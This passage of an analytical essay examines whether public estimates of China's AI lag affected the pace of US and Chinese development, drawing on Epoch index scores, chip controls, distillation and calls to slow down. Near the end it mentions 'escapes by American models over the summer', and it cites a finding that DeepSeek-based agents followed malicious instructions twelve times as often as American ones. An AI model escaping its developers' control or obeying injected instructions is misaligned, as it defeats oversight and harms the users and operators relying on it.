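| 1 May 2026 | CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 161.7 | 151.0 | 10.7 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 162.5 | 157.3 | 5.2 |

American models have set every record on this index. Since September 2024, the record has risen at a nearly constant rate of 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier kind of model. The faster rise began four months before R1, with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The pace didn't visibly change after any of the first three dates. Epoch's data end about six weeks after Kimi K3, which is too soon to judge the fourth.

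Published estimates could still have had a small effect that the index doesn't show. In mid-2025, the range Epoch's method predicted for the next record-setting model extended about 3 points on either side of the trend line. If an estimate had made American laboratories 10% faster, it would have added only 1.4 points in a year, too little to detect in the index. The laboratories would have had to work about 20% faster for a whole year for the change to stand out.

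Comparing the year before an event with the year after can also mislead. The best American score rose by about 16 points in the year before R1 and 12 in the year after. The best Chinese score, counting R1 itself, rose by about 23 points and then by 7. Both gains were smaller in the second year, more likely because the first year included each country's one-off jump from its first good reasoning models than because R1 slowed progress.

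The Chinese series matters more here because Chinese developers are the target of these estimates. A straight line through the Chinese models that set national records from R1 to Kimi K3 rises by about 11 points a year, somewhat less than the American line. But Chinese development probably sped up in the summer of 2026. Based on the trend in the earlier Chinese records, a model released in mid-July 2026 should have scored about 153. Kimi K3 scored 157, and within a month Alibaba and DeepSeek had also released models that scored above that trend.

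CAISI's May report probably did not lead to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out at most eleven weeks later. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Moonshot usually takes about six months between major releases, so it must have planned a model of this size well before May.

Some accounts made the Chinese advance look more sudden than it was. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed US models by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), however, described China as having gone very quickly from as much as five years behind to just a few months. Someone who had believed the lag was several years would mistake the correction of that estimate for rapid progress.

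### DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors

Both CAISI reports were about DeepSeek. If being tested makes a company work faster, DeepSeek should have sped up more than Chinese companies that CAISI had tested less or not yet tested. The next table gives each developer's best score on Epoch AI's index. It doesn't include GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

| Developer | By end of September 2025 | By end of April 2026 | By mid-August 2026 |
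|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 145.0 | 149.2 | 155.2 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 149.4 | 156.4 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 151.0 | 157.3 |
| Z.ai | 141.3 | 150.9 | 152.0 |

DeepSeek gained about 4 points in the seven months after the first report, the least of the four. Its pace hardly changed, from about 7.6 points a year between R1 and the report to 7.5 between the report and V4 Pro. Its releases didn't come faster either. It released an improved model two months after the report, and its next major release, V4 Pro, came almost five months later, in April.

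DeepSeek sped up after the second report, gaining 6 points in less than four months. Moonshot gained about 6 points over the same period and Alibaba gained 7, so something that affected all three companies is a better explanation than a report about one of them.

This comparison has weaknesses. Moonshot and Z.ai started from lower scores, which may have made their early gains easier. The other companies could also have responded to CAISI's reports, and the comparison would then hide any effect they shared with DeepSeek. CAISI also tested a Moonshot model in late 2025, so Moonshot is only a partial comparison. Still, DeepSeek's scores give no sign that a low rating led it to speed up in the months after September 2025.

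### Computing power and money

Several Chinese developers came to use more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, both from the autumn of 2025, took about the same amount, although Kimi K2 Thinking scored 6 points higher than R1. Alibaba may have used nearly four times as much for Qwen3-Max, but that figure is speculative, and the model scored below Kimi K2 Thinking. So in the year after R1, Chinese laboratories improved their models mostly without larger training runs. By October 2026 the largest Chinese runs had reached about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, five times R1's. This increase could explain at least part of the faster progress that summer.

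Announcements about spending are harder to interpret. On 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI and its partners announced that they would invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. They can't have planned that in response to R1. Alibaba's promise five weeks later to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years is a more plausible reaction. But Alibaba would have been reacting to DeepSeek's success and the demand it created for cloud services, not to a foreign estimate.

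A rival's progress can also frighten the leader's investors. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day after R1's release, because investors thought that cheap Chinese models might reduce demand for its chips. Kimi K3 raised the same doubt again. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* predicted that it would put pressure on American prices and valuations and weaken the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If investors had agreed, the news would have slowed American development. But *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reported that analysts expected demand for computing power to keep rising.

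The same news helps Chinese companies raise money. According to DW, American institutional investors had quietly bought more Chinese technology shares by July 2026, while DeepSeek and Moonshot were preparing to sell shares to the public. But extra capital speeds up a company only if it can buy what it is short of, and by the end of 2026 Chinese developers were short of advanced chips that the United States would not let them buy.

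### A rival's progress as an argument for speed

Chinese leaders have long cited China's lag behind other countries as a reason to work harder. In its national AI plan of July 2017, the State Council noted that the main developed countries treated AI as a major strategy, conceded that China trailed them, and set a goal of leading the world by 2030. It described China as behind even though a US government research plan published nine months earlier had shown China overtaking the United States in the number of papers on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should face up to the gap in AI and redouble its efforts.

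These statements show that Chinese leaders see being behind as a reason to move faster. They don't show that foreign estimates affect the country's pace, because the leaders can learn how far behind they are from their own scientists. Xi's remarks are also hard to connect to a change in the scores. The best Chinese score rose by less than 7 points in the year after R1, which is less than its average annual rise over the whole period.

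In the United States, Chinese progress has served mainly as an argument against slowing down. President Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call in January 2025. After Kimi K3 appeared, Axios wrote that tougher safety rules could slow American laboratories just as China accelerated, but that looser oversight would raise the risk of dangerous releases. Trump agreed to talks with China about AI risks in September 2026, but according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

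Such statements are easier to find than evidence that they changed anything. The American record was rising by 14 points a year before R1, and it kept rising at that rate afterward. The arguments may have prevented safety rules that would have slowed American development, but nobody can observe how fast it would have gone under those rules.

Besides China's electricity supply, Americans who oppose slowing down point to its talent and data, and Qian examines both. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Companies increasingly improve their models with specialised training data, and China's industry for such data is at an early stage. Qian concludes that neither talent nor data could change who leads in the time a slowdown might last.

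The argument about data is the more convincing of the two. The figure of 87 in 100 covers people who had already moved to the United States by 2019, so it excludes researchers who trained in China and stayed there. Qian cites DeepSeek as an example of China's ability to develop its own talent.

### From military findings to chip controls

An estimate can also slow its target by persuading the estimator's government to restrict what the target can buy. CSET's research on the Chinese army is a good example of an attempt to do this. On 20 April 2026, two days before a committee of the House of Representatives was due to discuss several bills on exports of AI technology to China, CSET published McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The article used thousands of Chinese army procurement documents to argue that American chips help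 the army in two ways.

China's army uses commercial models that Chinese companies trained on American chips. In August 2025, for example, one unit asked for a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. In another document, the army requested a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick reason that the most capable Chinese models come from companies, not the government, so restricting the companies' computing power will also hold back the army.

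The army itself also tries to buy the chips. In May 2025 a military laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, which companies may not export to China without a US licence. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but say they can't tell from the documents how much of it the army uses.

Sixteen chips are far too few to train a leading model, so the case for broad controls rests mostly on the first argument. But the army can keep using any model that is already public, and it may not need the latest one to translate documents. Controls would therefore do more to limit future uses that need better models than to take away what the army already has.

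Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the Chinese army doesn't need American chips and "simply can't rely" on them because of security concerns. Many of the documents require domestic technology, which partly supports his claim, but some request Nvidia chips by name, so at least some units were willing to rely on them.

Policy depended on more than the findings. In December 2025, two months after CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were behind, the Trump administration created a way to license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. When McFaul and Bresnick wrote, Congress had considered dozens of measures to tighten controls and passed none of them. The two thought the White House might use the restrictions as leverage in talks with China.

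The controls became much tighter on 19 November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* describes a rule that requires a licence when Chinese companies use more than about 750 H100s, or equivalent computing power, in data centres outside the United States. This threshold is low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so by a rough calculation, 750 of them would need almost eight months to train Kimi K2.5, and more than two years to train a model that needs as much computing power as the largest Chinese ones of October 2026.

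Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. It expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all foreign computing power, according to a person with knowledge of its operations. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until mid-2027.

On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored 9 points higher than Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released six months earlier. If Kimi K4 is also 9 points better but takes a year to release, Moonshot will fall about 5 points further behind the American frontier, which gains 14 points a year. That would add roughly four months to Moonshot's lag, which is much larger than any effect visible after CAISI's reports.

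Z.ai's delay is harder to attribute to the chip rule, because the company had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, the month the rule took effect, and existing data centres had 90 days to obtain licences. One of The Business Times' sources partly blamed American measures against distillation for the delay, and expected the rule to cause a further delay into 2027. The sources are unnamed, and a company with a late product may prefer to blame American policy. But Moonshot also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia and began looking for computing power in Europe, which suggests it took the rule seriously.

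There is reasonably good evidence that controls slow their target, but poor evidence that estimates produced these controls. The officials who wrote the November rule had access to CSET's findings, but also to news of a scandal at Nvidia, and Kimi K3 had already made Chinese AI a more urgent subject in Washington. DW reported that in the days after Kimi K3's release, Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Beijing called this "technological bullying". The November rule instead restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

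### Domestic chips and other ways around the controls

Critics of chip controls argue that the controls make Chinese companies more efficient and create a market for Chinese chips. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that the controls had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient". The flat computing figures for 2025 are consistent with this, since those laboratories got better results from training runs of about the same size. In late November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models with two or three trillion. Some of these gains may have come from distillation instead, in which case they would owe as much to American progress as to Chinese ingenuity. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

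Some Chinese AI companies are also turning to domestic chips. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's platform to Huawei's. Z.ai has reportedly used Huawei chips for training, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

Whether controls slow China in the long run depends on how quickly domestic substitutes improve. Suppose a Chinese company could have 100 units of foreign computing power, growing by 30% a year. A control leaves it with 40 units of domestic computing power, which grow by 80% a year because every Chinese company now has to buy from domestic suppliers. In a little less than three years, the company will have as much computing power as it would have had without the control, and after that it will have more. If the domestic supply grows by only 40% a year, catching up will take more than twelve years. The control slows the company at first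 in both cases, so an estimator that expects the next few years to be decisive will care less about the substitutes.

Supporters of controls can reply that Beijing wanted domestic chips anyway. McFaul and Bresnick mention recent official guidance that aims to limit Chinese laboratories' use of foreign chips, at a time when Washington had become more willing to sell them. If Beijing would push for self-sufficiency regardless, American controls add little to that push and still reduce the supply of chips. The shortage looks real for now. According to The Business Times' source, Moonshot doesn't expect computing capacity in China to make up for what it would lose abroad.

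### How secrecy costs speed

A developer that responds to exposure by hiding its work also gives up some of the outside help that makes it fast. Graylin pointed out that Chinese laboratories with open models can enlist developers around the world to test and improve those models. A company that stops publishing its models has to pay for this help or do without. The loss would affect DeepSeek more than most, because at the end of 2025 it had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, according to Qian.

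Secrecy would also make recruiting harder. Chinese laboratories already struggle to attract researchers from the United States, since they pay about an eighth as much and have less computing power for experiments. They can still offer researchers the chance to publish influential open models, which a secret programme could not.

Hiding from the US government can also slow a Chinese company's AI development. The operator of a foreign data centre now needs a licence to sell such a company large amounts of computing power, so it can hardly keep the customer secret from Washington. To train a model privately, the company would have to use whatever computing power it can get in China. Earlier states that hid nuclear programmes faced the same trade-off and accepted slower progress in return for secrecy.

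American secrecy has also slowed Chinese developers. As OpenAI and Anthropic got better at detecting distillation and hid more of their models' reasoning, Chinese companies found it harder to train on those models' answers. According to The Business Times, such safeguards slowed Moonshot's development, and the company has begun distilling from Google and Meta models instead. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, up from the 16 million it reported in February. The increase could mean more copying or better detection, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards work. But if the sources are right, one side's secrecy can slow the other even when neither has published a new estimate.

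### Complacency and room for caution

Axios wrote in July 2026 that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Such comfort can lead the country that is ahead to work less hard or to be more careful, but neither effect is visible in the American scores. The gap on Epoch AI's index doubled between September 2025 and May 2026 because American models improved faster than Chinese ones, the opposite of what we would expect if American developers had become complacent. No American model beat Claude Fable 5's June score before Epoch's data end in August, but an earlier record had also stood for more than three months in early 2025.

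In a June 2026 report, CNAS called advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat, even though it put Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind. According to The Washington Times (2026), the report said that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. CNAS used this figure as evidence of danger, but it came from CAISI's first DeepSeek report, which had described it as a weakness of the Chinese models. A low estimate of a rival's models can therefore still alarm readers if the models' weaknesses are themselves a risk.

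In the September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. Qian quotes him as saying that American companies' lead over China limits how far democracies can do this, because otherwise Chinese projects "will pull ahead". An estimate of that lead would then help show how far the United States could slow down without falling behind.

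If Chinese models gain 11 points a year on Epoch's index and American developers slow from 14 points a year to 7, the gap closes by 4 points a year. At that rate, the 10.7-point gap of May 2026 would have lasted about 32 months, and the 5.2-point gap after Kimi K3 would last about 16. If American progress stopped completely, the gaps would last about 12 months and 6 months. The time American developers could slow down or stop before losing their lead thus halved in eleven weeks. Kimi K3 accounted for about two thirds of the change, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had already narrowed the gap in May.

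These figures hold only if Chinese developers would keep their pace whatever the Americans did. But some of them may depend on American models for training data, and all of them can learn from American models what is possible. If an American slowdown reduced the Chinese pace from 11 points a year to 9, the 16 months would become 31. How much Chinese progress depends on American progress therefore matters about as much as the size of the gap, but it gets far less attention in public estimates.

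Amodei also wanted democracies to keep their lead as large as possible. A higher estimate of the American lead may never persuade the people Qian met in Washington to slow down, since none of them could say what lead would be enough. The timing of the debate also suggests that a larger estimated lead does not prompt calls to slow down. The gap on Epoch's index was about twice as large at the start of May 2026 as in mid-July, but Amodei made his call in September, after Chinese models had narrowed it. The escapes by American models over the summer are a more likely reason for the call than any estimate of Chinese progress. The estimates then served as an argument about how far a slowdown could go.

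Later that month, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two governments agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. They don't mention which country is ahead or set any limit on the pace of AI development.

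On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue forward in Shenzhen, around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. The American rule on foreign data centres took effect on 19 November. Shared testing methods might eventually give both governments estimates that they trust, but Bessent did not mention comparing the two countries' results.
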